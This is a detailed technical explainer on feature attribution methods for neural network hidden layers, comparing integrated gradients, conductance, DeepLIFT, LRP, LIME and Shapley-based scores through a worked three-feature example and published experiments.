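Gradient times activation estimates the effect of removing feature i by extending the output's current slope in a straight line to where the feature's activation is zero. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this score, because if its activation grows by some factor, its slope shrinks by the same factor. For a concept dictionary, the score is the coefficient u_i times the slope with respect to u_i.

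The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the feature over that whole stretch. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, show how it overshoots otherwise. Take a single hidden unit y that feeds max(y − 1, 0). At y = 1.1 the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so gradient times activation gives the unit a score of 1.1, eleven times the entire output. (The paper prints the activation as just below 1, where the output and the score would both be zero.)

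In the three-feature network, the slopes at the activation (1, 1, 1) are 2, 0 and 0, so the scores are (2, 0, 0). The estimated total is 2, but the output is 5. The missing 3 logits come from wheel and hubcap, which score 0 because increasing their sum further would not raise the output.

Saturation is the only cause of the gap. If we lower the wheel and hubcap activations to 0.4 each in the same network, their sum falls below the ceiling of 1. The output is then 2 + 3·0.8 = 4.4, the slopes are 2, 3 and 3, and gradient times activation gives (2, 1.2, 1.2), which also sums to 4.4.

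### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to use the slopes from before the function went flat. Sundararajan and colleagues move the features from the baseline to their actual values in a straight line, average the slopes along the way, and multiply by the distance each feature has moved. They defined the method for inputs, but it works equally well on the upper network. With baseline activation a′, the integrated gradient of feature i is

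φi = (ai − a′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂ai (a′ + t(a − a′)) dt.

In the three-feature network with a baseline of zero, the path is (t, t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1:

| t | Output | Slopes (road, wheel, hubcap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 3, 3 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2, 3, 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | ceiling reached |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2, 0, 0 |

Wheel and hubcap each have a slope of 3 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, an average of 1.5. Road has a slope of 2 throughout. Each feature moves by 1, so its score equals its average slope. Road scores 2 and wheel and hubcap score 1.5 each, for a total of 5.

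The scores always sum to the change in output. At each small step along the path, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. A feature's score is its share of these changes added up over all the steps, so the scores together equal the total change. This holds for any path from a′ to a, so there is a family of path methods, all complete in this sense.

Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, for which Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 steps. A single step, with the gradient taken at the end of the path, gives gradient times activation again.

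Different paths can give different scores. If wheel goes from 0 to 1 before hubcap does, wheel gets all 3 logits and hubcap gets none, while the reverse order gives all 3 to hubcap. Averaging over all such orders gives Shapley values, which here are also (2, 1.5, 1.5). But integrated gradients, which uses the straight-line path, doesn't always match Shapley values. For min(x1, x2) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives x1 the whole output, while Shapley values give each feature one half. They call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

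They argued for the straight line because it is the simplest path and gives identical scores to features with identical roles and values. They also claimed that only path methods satisfy four axioms: completeness, linearity, a zero score for any feature the function doesn't depend on, and implementation invariance, which means that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* found that this claim is false as stated. The underlying theorem comes from economics, where it is used to divide a project's cost among its users. It assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost, but a logit can fall as a feature's value rises. The paper restores the result by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Sarpong and Commey point out that even the repaired results single out the straight line only after one has fixed the class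 of methods and the path.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that path methods are well defined when the gradient exists and is continuous, which networks with ReLU or max functions don't guarantee. Crossing a kink at one point, as the path above does at t = 0.5, doesn't affect the scores. But if both features in max(a2, a3) rise together from 0 to 1, the whole path runs along the kink, where the gradient isn't defined, and the scores depend on which value the software uses for a tie.

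### Conductance and internal influence

At a hidden layer there are two natural ways to get from baseline to activation. The formula above draws a straight line through activation space. Dhamdhere and colleagues draw it through input space, from a baseline image x′ (usually black) to the photograph x, and let the lower network carry the activations along. They define the conductance of neuron j as the part of the pixels' integrated gradients that flows through it:

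Cond j = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂aj) · (∂aj/∂xi) dt,

where i runs over the pixels and the slopes are taken at x′ + t(x − x′).

Shrikumar and colleagues simplified this. The factor xi − x′i is the rate at which pixel i changes along the path. Moving the sum inside the integral leaves Σi (∂aj/∂xi)(dxi/dt), and by the chain rule this is just the rate at which the neuron itself changes. So

Cond j = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂aj) · (daj/dt) dt.

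Conductance is therefore a path method on the upper network, and its path is the curve that the activations trace as the image brightens from black. Like other path methods, it satisfies completeness, so the conductances of a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The shape of the curve can change the scores substantially. Suppose that as a photograph brightens, the wheel detector rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and the hubcap detector does so during the second half. The wheel detector alone brings the output to the point where it stops rising, so the hubcap detector's later rise has no effect. The conductances are (2, 3, 0), compared with (2, 1.5, 1.5) for the straight line through activation space, even though the upper network, the baseline activation and the final activation are the same in both cases. Conductance therefore partly describes the lower network, and two photographs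 that produce identical activations can get different scores. Its advantage is that every activation on the curve comes from an actual input, while a straight line through activation space may pass through activations that no input would produce. However, a nearly black photograph isn't a typical input either.

Leino and colleagues dispense with the multiplication by distance. Their internal influence is the average slope over a distribution P of inputs,

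χj = ∫ ∂g/∂aj (h(x)) · P(x) dx.

If P contains a single input, the measure is the ordinary gradient. If P contains every zebra photograph, the measure is the average sensitivity for the class. P can also contain the dimmed copies of one photograph. The measure then averages the same slopes as conductance, but without weighting them by how much the neuron's activation changes as the photograph brightens. One of its axioms requires the measure to depend only on the model's behaviour on inputs in P. Leino and colleagues consider this important because a network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, and they criticise integrated gradients for lacking this requirement.

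Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, a neuron computes −x and the output equals the neuron. Moving x from 0 to 1 takes the output from 0 to −1, yet the neuron's influence is +1, while its conductance is −1. The two signs don't conflict. Influence is positive because raising the neuron raises the output, and conductance is negative because the neuron went down on this input.

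The table sets the five scores side by side.

| Score | Where the slopes are taken | Multiplied by | Three-feature example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | at the activation | nothing | (2, 0, 0) |
| Gradient times activation | at the activation | the activation | (2, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | on a straight line from the baseline activation | distance from the baseline | (2, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Conductance | on the curve that the lower network traces | the neuron's change at each step | depends on the lower network |
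| Internal influence | over a chosen set of inputs | nothing | depends on the set |

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well the scores from four methods track the effect of removing a neuron. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they found the ten filters (channels) in an Inception network that each method scored highest, switched them off one at a time, and correlated the drop in the logit with the score. The correlation was 0.07 for plain activation, 0.49 for internal influence, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation.

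Gradient times activation, the simplest of the three gradient-based scores, performed best, as predicted in the paper, because it comes close to estimating the effect of removing one filter while the others stay. Similarly, in the three-feature network, the scores (2, 0, 0) correctly predict the effect of removing each feature alone, unlike (2, 1.5, 1.5). The result doesn't show that gradient times activation would predict the effect of removing several filters together.

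In a second test, removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after 3.7 filters on average, out of 5,484, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 photographs. The conductance result is impressive, but the paper doesn't report the more interesting comparison, with gradient times activation.

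### DeepLIFT

Path methods need many backward passes, but DeepLIFT, from the 2017 paper *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoids the saturation problem with a single pass. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear function in the backward pass with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, both measured between a reference input and the actual input.

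In the three-feature network, with a reference of zero, the sum a2 + a3 goes from 0 to 2 and min(1, a2 + a3) goes from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, one half, instead of the slope, which is zero. Multiplying the ratio by the weight of 3 gives wheel and hubcap 1.5 each. These scores match the integrated gradients, and Shrikumar and colleagues quote an earlier finding that the two methods correlate highly in practice.

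The drawback is that the scores depend on how the network computes its function. For example, with x2 ≥ 0, these two expressions are always equal:

ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2).

At (3, 1), with a reference of zero, both versions output 1. The Rescale rule assigns (1.5, −0.5) to the first and (2, −1) to the second, while integrated gradients assigns (1.5, −0.5) to both. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this lack of implementation invariance in the Rescale rule as a fundamental weakness, since training can arrive at either version by chance. An explanation at a hidden layer already depends on where the network is cut, because two networks with the same outputs can have quite different hidden layers. It would still be better if the scores depended only on what the upper network computes and not on how it is wired.

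Shrikumar and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with integrated gradients on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the tenth of a layer's neurons that differed most from their reference values to those values, then measured the gap between the resulting change in output and the sum of those neurons' scores. With the default settings, which use a second rule called RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, DeepLIFT's mean error was 8 per cent lower than that of integrated gradients at the first convolutional layer and 43 per cent lower at the second. With the Rescale rule alone, the two methods' errors were almost the same. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from the reference also did about as well as integrated gradients. Saturation probably had little effect in this test, and the researchers warn against relying on that simpler score elsewhere.

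### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it down layer by layer. In the basic rule, as Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe it, a neuron j that holds relevance Rj divides it among the neurons below in proportion to what each supplied:

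Ri←j = (zij / zj) · Rj, where zij = ai·wij and zj = Σi zij.

Neuron i then sums the relevance it receives from all the neurons above it. The shares zij/zj sum to one, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation. Passing relevance down to the pixels also produces a score for every hidden neuron.

In the three-feature network, road contributes 2 to the output of 5, and the capped term contributes 3. LRP divides the 3 between wheel and hubcap in proportion to their activations, so the scores are again 2 for road and 1.5 each for wheel and hubcap.

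Conservation keeps the total relevance constant. Like completeness, it doesn't ensure that each neuron gets the right amount or stop the scores from growing very large. For example, if two neurons contribute 10 and −9.9 to a sum of 0.1 with a relevance of 1, their shares of that relevance are 100 and −99.

Constant terms also cause difficulty. A network can compute min(1, a2 + a3) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a2 − a3). At the activation (1, 1, 1), the ReLU outputs zero, so the whole value comes from the constant 1. LRP's basic rule then assigns all 3 logits to the constant and none to wheel or hubcap. The scores still sum to the output if the constant is included, but the features get (2, 0, 0), the same scores that saturation originally produced.

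Conservation doesn't justify adding up scores to predict the effect of a removal either. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that in DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the scores of all the neurons add up to the effect of resetting all of them, but the total for a subset, such as the wheel neuron alone, need not equal the effect of resetting that subset.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) uses LRP to connect a hidden channel to the image. It runs the usual backward pass from the logit to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except the one of interest to zero, and then continues down to the pixels. For a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues keep the channel they identify as "fur" and get a heatmap of where fur contributed to the output "dog". Because relevance is conserved, the heatmap sums to the channel's relevance at the hidden layer. In their example, fur contributes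 more than a channel for eyes. The ordinary LRP heatmap does not show this because it adds the channels together.

Attribution can also stop at a lower hidden layer instead of the pixels. For a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a VGG16 channel that responds to animals on branches to lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This explains some of what a hidden-layer score leaves out about the lower network. The researchers named the channels based on their own interpretation of example images, as they acknowledge for a similar analysis of a woodpecker.

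CRP masks only the backward pass, so all the activations, and therefore the proportions zij/zj, come from the intact network. The result is a share of the original output, not a prediction of what the network would do without a given channel.

### Cost, baseline and output

Gradients, gradient times activation, DeepLIFT and LRP each take one backward pass. CRP takes one for each set of channels. Integrated gradients at a hidden layer takes one per step, but only through the upper network, so it takes little compute at a late layer. Conductance runs the whole network at every step because it needs the activations for each intermediate image. The original implementation was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their removal test to 100 images. A simplified formula is faster and uses only standard gradient operations. In Shrikumar and colleagues' experiment, it took 564 seconds with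 ten steps, compared with about 15 for DeepLIFT, though they say that better batching would narrow the gap. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later used the simplified formula to find important neurons in a search model that reads a query and a document together.

The baseline determines which features can get a nonzero score. Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's average gradient along the path by the feature's difference from its baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline scores zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* mentions a photograph of a blackbird, whose black pixels get no credit when the baseline is a black image. At a hidden layer, neurons with zero activation likewise get no credit when the baseline is zero. Suppose each unit of activation in a stripe detector lowers the logit for "horse" by 2, and the detector's activation is 0 on a photograph of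 a horse. With a baseline of zero, its score is 0. With its average activation as the baseline, say 0.5, the absence of stripes contributes (0 − 0.5)·(−2) = 1 logit. The second baseline is probably more useful for explaining why the network chose "horse" over "zebra".

Conductance and DeepLIFT take their baseline activations from a reference input. A black image generally doesn't produce zero activations because the neurons have biases, so the scores can differ from those computed with a baseline of zero activation, even when everything else is the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* describes a common fix, which is to average the scores over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample of training images. It also reports that integrated gradients can be hypersensitive to small input changes for a common class of functions.

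Other methods change the path, often to reduce the noise that builds up where the gradient fluctuates. One gradually removes blur from an image, and another chooses the path's direction at each step. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also uses a path that isn't a straight line, and notes that every such path keeps the main axioms except possibly symmetry.

Finally, one has to decide which output to explain. Probabilities saturate, so they are a worse choice than they may seem. Suppose the three-feature network has two classes, "car" and another whose logit is always 0. The output of 5 then gives "car" a probability of 0.993, up from 0.5 at the baseline. At an output of 5, the probability rises by only 0.0066 per logit, so gradient times activation gives road a score of 0.013 and the other two features 0. These scores add up to less than 3 per cent of the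 rise in probability.

Integrated gradients accounts for all of it but ranks the features differently:

| Output explained | Road | Wheel | Hubcap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.132 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.493 |

Road ranks first for the logit and last for the probability. Halfway along the path, the logit has reached 4 and the probability is already 0.982. In the second half, only road raises the logit, which by then barely changes the probability. The log-probability has the same problem, since its slope with respect to the logit also approaches zero as the probability approaches one.

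Both Dhamdhere and colleagues and Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit. But only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a feature that adds 2 to the logit of every class scores 2 for each class even though it doesn't change the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's average contribution across the classes, which brings its score to zero.

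## Fitting a linear surrogate to masked activations, as LIME does

Another way to score features uses no gradients. It runs the network many times, switching off a different combination of features each time, and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which features were on, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

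### LIME on images

To explain one output f(x), such as the probability of "electric guitar" for a photograph, LIME works as follows.

1. Cut the photograph into patches of adjacent, similar pixels (superpixels). These are the features.
2. Draw random masks z, lists of ones and zeros that record which patches are on.
3. For each mask, grey out the patches that are off and run the model on the result.
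4. Give each masked image a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. A small σ means that only nearly intact images count.
5. Choose the intercept w0 and the coefficients w that minimise Σ π(z)·(f(z) − w0 − w·z)², summed over the masks.
6. Read the coefficients as scores and highlight the patches with the largest ones.

The 2016 version allows only K nonzero coefficients, to keep explanations short. It picks the K patches with Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits those K by least squares. By default, the software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little. Both versions need many runs of the network, and explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes in 2016.

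Ribeiro and colleagues described two limits of the method. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, which no list of patches can explain. A model may also be so nonlinear around the image that no linear surrogate is faithful. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the masked runs and showing the user the result.

LIME's scores are less local than its name suggests. In the 2016 paper, the number of patches left on is random, so some masked images are nearly intact. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses the software, which instead turns each patch on or off with equal probability. With 60 patches, a typical number, almost every mask has about half its patches off, and a run of 1,000 masks will usually contain none with even three quarters of the patches on. The kernel only reweights the masks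 in the sample. At the default width, it gives a mask with 24 patches off about twice the weight of one with 36 off. The scores therefore describe how the model responds to images with roughly half their content missing.

### LIME at a hidden layer

The same steps work on the upper network g. The lower network runs once to produce the activation a. For each mask, feature i keeps its value ai if it is on and takes its baseline value if it is off, and then only the upper network runs. The features can be channels, grid positions or the coefficients of a concept dictionary.

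Concepts can be masked in two ways. The first rebuilds the activation from the concepts that are on, which drops whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The second subtracts the concepts that are off from the real activation, which keeps that residual, so the network's output is unchanged when every concept is on.

Each run takes less compute at a hidden layer than at the input, especially near the output, because only the later layers have to be run. With ten concepts, there are only 1,024 possible masks, so one can run them all instead of sampling at random. But with the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, an unpenalised regression needs at least 2,049 runs to have a unique solution, and more to average out the noise.

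### How the kernel width changes the scores

In the three-feature network, the output is 2 for road plus 3 if wheel, hubcap or both are on. Fitting a linear surrogate to its masks gives different scores under different weightings:

| Weighting of the masks | Road | Wheel | Hubcap | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equally | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| The software's default kernel | 1.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.88 |
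| Only the full mask and the three single removals | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first row uses a very wide kernel, which gives all masks equal weight, so wheel's coefficient is its average effect over all states of the other features. Wheel adds 3 when hubcap is off and nothing when hubcap is on, so the average is 1.5. The last row uses a very narrow kernel, under which hubcap is on whenever wheel is off, so wheel's coefficient is 0. The default kernel gives a mixture of the two, and the resulting coefficient of 0.69 is hard to interpret.

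The kernel width therefore determines which quantity the surrogate estimates, and collecting more masks doesn't settle which width is better. A narrow kernel measures the effect of removing one feature from an otherwise intact activation, as gradient times activation did in this example, while a wide kernel measures a feature's average effect across many combinations.

### What the surrogate misses

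The equally weighted surrogate reproduces 79% of the output's variance across the masks (R² = 0.79). It predicts 0.75 for the empty mask, where the output is 0, and 2.25 for wheel alone, where the output is 3. For wheel and hubcap together, it predicts 3.75, where the output is also 3. Adding road raises both the prediction and the output by 2, so the prediction is 0.75 too high or too low on every mask.

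The missing 21 per cent is the interaction between wheel and hubcap. When features are either on or off, min(1, z2 + z3) equals z2 + z3 − z2·z3, so

g = 2·z1 + 3·z2 + 3·z3 − 3·z2·z3.

Only the last term is nonlinear. The surrogate's squared error is 0.75² = 0.5625 on each mask, which is about 21% of the output's variance of 2.6875.

A high R² can be misleading. The narrow weighting fits four coefficients to four masks, so R² is 1, but the surrogate is still off by 3 when wheel and hubcap are both masked. R² is informative only when reported with the set of masks used to compute it, and only if there are many more masks than coefficients.

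### What image LIME converges to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows, and derived a formula for those values. It is complicated in general, but if the kernel is wide enough to weight all masks equally, it reduces to

βj = 2·(E[f | zj = 1] − E[f]),

where E[f] is the mean output over all masks and E[f | zj = 1] is the mean over masks with patch j on. In the three-feature network, these means are 3.25 overall and 4 with wheel on, which gives 1.5 again.

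The proof also gives a number of masks that guarantees scores close to the limit, but it is too large to be useful in practice. It grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and exponentially as the kernel narrows. For 60 patches at the default kernel width, it exceeds 10^40, ignoring constant factors, while the default number of masks is 1,000. Garreau and Mardaoui concede that their bound is poor in such cases, and the scores presumably get close to the limit with far fewer masks.

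LIME recovers a linear model. As the number of samples grows, a patch's score converges to the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the pixel's difference from the fill colour, whatever the kernel width. The same holds for the last hidden layer of a classifier, where the logit is linear in the activation. With a zero baseline, each neuron's score there is its activation times its weight, which gradient times activation computes exactly in one backward pass.

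Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the fill colour. If the shape lies across p patches, a wide kernel gives each of them about 1/2^(p−1) and the other patches about zero. They find this sensible because only the relevant patches get credit, but the credit is oddly small. If the shape covers five patches, each gets about 1/16, although removing any one of them takes the output from 1 to 0. Together they account for less than a third of the output. The surrogate's R² would be about 0.16, which is at least low enough to show the user that something is wrong.

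For smooth models, LIME's scores resemble integrated gradients. If the model is replaced with a linear one whose slopes are the model's average gradients along the straight path from the filled image to the original, LIME's score for a patch equals the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. How closely the two methods agree on a real network depends on how nonlinear the network is. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five patches from each method on 1,000 images per model, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for one with twelve layers and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 by chance. An index of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five patches. The methods differed more in the size of their scores than in their choice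 of patches.

### The first test of LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough that the features they used were known. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the models used, on both datasets and for both kinds of model.

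A competing procedure that removed words one at a time did substantially worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often changed nothing. Wheel and hubcap create the same problem, which is a good reason to mask several features at once.

The result is weak evidence about deep networks, though. Logistic regression is already nearly linear, and an explanation with ten coefficients suits models that use ten words. Recall also measures only whether LIME found the right words, not whether it scored them correctly.

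They also ran a test with people, for which they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This suggests that a correct explanation helps people, but the test used only one classifier, and its flaw was unusually obvious.

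### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's kernel is a heuristic choice, and game theory offers an alternative. Start from the baseline and switch the features on one at a time in a random order, noting how much the output rises when feature i goes on. The Shapley value of feature i is the average rise over all possible orders. Written over sets of features instead of orders, it is

φi = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)],

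where S runs over the sets that don't contain i, |S| is the size of the set, and g(S) is the output with only the features in S on. For the three-feature network, this gives (2, 1.5, 1.5) again.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties: the scores satisfy completeness, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination.

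They then showed that LIME's regression produces exactly these scores if one drops the penalty and weights each mask by

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k)·k·(n − k)],

where k is the number of features on and C(n, k) is the number of masks with k features on. They named this method KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the surrogate to match the network at both. Among the rest, masks with almost everything on or almost everything off count most. With ten features, a mask with a single feature on gets 70 times the weight of one with five on. LIME's kernel, by contrast, falls steadily from the full mask to the empty one. Han and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure, which draws masks in proportion to the Shapley weights and then fits them all equally.

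In the three-feature network, KernelSHAP's scores match those from equal weighting, but its intercept is 0 instead of 0.75. Its surrogate therefore predicts the full activation's output of 5 exactly, whereas the equally weighted surrogate predicts 5.75. KernelSHAP fits the partial masks less well, and its squared errors over all eight masks sum to 9 instead of 4.5. In the five-patch detector, the scores also differ. KernelSHAP gives each patch 1/5, so the scores add up to the output, while LIME with a wide kernel gives each 1/16.

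The regression is also an efficient way to estimate Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 paper on the same connection, compared it with averaging over a sample of feature orders. Regression with a penalty was much more accurate for two nonlinear decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using 3 out of 100.

Lundberg and Lee represent an absent feature by averaging the output over the values it might take given the features that are present, rather than by setting it to a fixed baseline. Because that average is hard to compute, practical versions assume that the features are independent, and sometimes also that the model is linear, which lets them replace each absent feature with its mean. Neither assumption is safe at a hidden layer. For example, a wheel detector and a hubcap detector will tend to fire together, so they are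 not independent. The uniqueness result holds only after the user has chosen how to represent an absent feature.

### RISE and Sobol indices

One can summarise the same masked runs without fitting a regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score a pixel by the mean output over all masks that keep it. They object that LIME's superpixels may not match the regions the model uses. RISE instead makes each mask by drawing a coarse grid of ones and zeros, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it at random. The resulting masks have soft edges and don't follow the image's contours.

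With equally likely masks, RISE scores road 4.25 and wheel and hubcap 4 each. A feature with no effect on the output would score 3.25, the mean over all masks, so the scores aren't contributions and their sum isn't useful. Subtracting 3.25 from each score and doubling the result gives 2 for road and 1.5 each for wheel and hubcap, so RISE ranks the features in the same order as LIME with a very wide kernel.

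Sobol indices show the interactions that the other summaries hide. They come from engineering and physics, and Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted them to image classifiers. The idea is to divide the variance of the output over random masks among single features, pairs, triples and so on. A feature's first-order index is the share due to it alone,

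Si = Var(E[g | zi]) / Var(g),

and its total index adds every interaction that involves it.

For the three-feature network with on/off masks, the first-order indices are 37 per cent for road and 21 per cent each for wheel and hubcap. The interaction between wheel and hubcap accounts for the remaining 21 per cent, which is the share of the variance that the linear surrogate left unexplained. The total indices are 37 per cent for road and 42 per cent for each of the others, so road ranks last instead of first. A large gap between a feature's two indices shows that its effect depends on other features, which a single LIME score cannot indicate. Variance has no sign, however, so a feature that lowers the logit gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount. Fel, Cadène and colleagues also allow features to be partly on, which would change these numbers.

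### Different scores on different runs

Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs on the same image can give different explanations. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained Inception V3's prediction of "Bernese mountain dog" three times with 100 masks each, about as many as their machine could run in 20 seconds. The three explanations highlighted noticeably different patches. The team also repeated explanations 200 times on a table of house prices and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. Agreement was very low with fewer than about 200 samples per explanation and improved quickly with more.

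Interactions between features cause both the noise and a poor fit. They make the coefficients depend on which combinations of features the sample contains. If the output were exactly linear in the masks, any sufficiently large and varied set of masks would give the same coefficients, apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty. With equal weights, the typical error in a coefficient is roughly twice the surrogate's error per mask, divided by the square root of the number of masks. In the three-feature network, that is 0.15 for 100 masks and 0.05 for 1,000.

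Limiting the number of features makes small fluctuations look large. Suppose LIME may report only two of the three features. It picks road, and then either wheel or hubcap depending on the fluctuations, since their true coefficients are equal. One user then reads that the network relies on the wheel, and another that it relies on the hubcap.

Instability is thus partly due to limited compute, and using a hidden layer helps because each run takes less of it. More runs can't fix the dependence on kernel width, which Zhao and colleagues call a notorious problem. They know of no effective way to find the best width, and say the usual practice is to try several and see whether the explanations make sense. But this selects for plausibility, and a user who expects the network to rely on wheels can keep changing the width until it seems to.

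### Patches, fill colours and unfamiliar images

LIME's scores also depend on how the user removes a patch. By default, the software fills the patch with the patch's average colour. A patch of clear blue sky then hardly changes and scores near zero, even if the model relies on it. Using a fixed colour avoids this but can add misleading evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that when they blacked out prairie grouse, a classifier often predicted "black grouse". The outline of the mask can also reveal the hidden object, as when the hole is shaped like sunglasses.

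They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 × 16 pixel squares, blacked out the squares step by step, and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole process. Average accuracy was 0.34 when they removed the most important squares first and 0.18 when they removed squares in random order, although removing the most important squares first should do the most damage. They explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes. Much of what LIME measures with such masks is therefore the network's response to the masking.

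Their remedy, layer masking, carries the mask through the hidden layers so that the network processes only the visible part of the image. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow strip beyond the visible region with averages of neighbouring values to prevent an artificial edge. After the convolution, a position counts as visible if any visible value fed into it. The final pooling step averages over visible positions only. With layer masking, average accuracy was lower when the most important squares were removed first (0.48) than when squares were removed at random (0.58), as expected. ResNet-50 stayed above 70 per cent accuracy with half the squares removed.

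They then ran LIME with each kind of masking on 512 images, greyed out the 20 highest-scoring patches, and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. Quickshift and SLIC are two common algorithms for dividing images into superpixels.

| Masking during LIME | Quickshift | 16 × 16 squares | SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| Grey | 0.348 | 0.609 | 0.574 |
| Layer masking | 0.229 | 0.334 | 0.406 |

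Layer masking has the best score in every column. This is fairly strong evidence for layer masking, because the test removes patches by greying them out, which should favour the LIME scores computed with grey. Comparisons between columns are less reliable, since 20 patches may cover more of the image under one algorithm than under another.

Layer masking could help at a hidden layer when the features are grid positions, because the upper network can skip a position. The network can't skip a channel in the same way, because every filter above requires a value from that channel. The user therefore still has to supply a baseline for masked channels, and likewise for concepts, and the resulting activation may be off-distribution, just as a half-black photograph is.

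### Attempts to repair LIME

Most proposed repairs change how LIME draws the masks, how it weights them, or what kind of surrogate it fits. BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the regression. The user supplies a first guess at the scores, perhaps from another attribution method or from explanations of similar inputs, and BayLIME takes a weighted average of this guess and LIME's own estimate. The guess is treated as equivalent to a chosen number of samples. If that number is 200 and LIME collects 100 real samples at full weight, the guess gets two thirds of the weight in the simplest case.

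BayLIME uses the same guess each time, which makes repeated explanations agree. Without an informative guess, it was no more consistent than LIME. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad guess could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

Better evidence comes from their test on networks with a backdoor, a small pattern that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. A correct explanation should highlight this pattern, so the test measures how much the highlighted area overlaps it, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). BayLIME's guess came from a tool for detecting backdoors. On one network, the overlap was 0.385 for LIME and 0.406 for BayLIME, and on another it was 0.599 and 0.637. These gains are modest, but the guess helped even though the tool's own overlap was only 0 and 0.15.

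Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, change LIME's weighting by measuring closeness in the compressed hidden layer of an autoencoder. They also generate one large pool of samples in advance. On three small medical datasets, their surrogates had a higher R² than LIME's and coefficients that varied less over ten runs. But the networks had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, and the stability test used one patient record from each dataset.

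*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear surrogate with boosted decision trees. It masks regions of retinal photographs, records how strongly a model detects concepts such as blood vessels, and fits the trees to the results. The best R² is 0.85, which isn't comparable with an R² from LIME because decision trees can represent interactions. For the same reason, the trees have no coefficients to read as scores. The method examines how the lower network turns regions into concepts, but not how the upper network uses those concepts.

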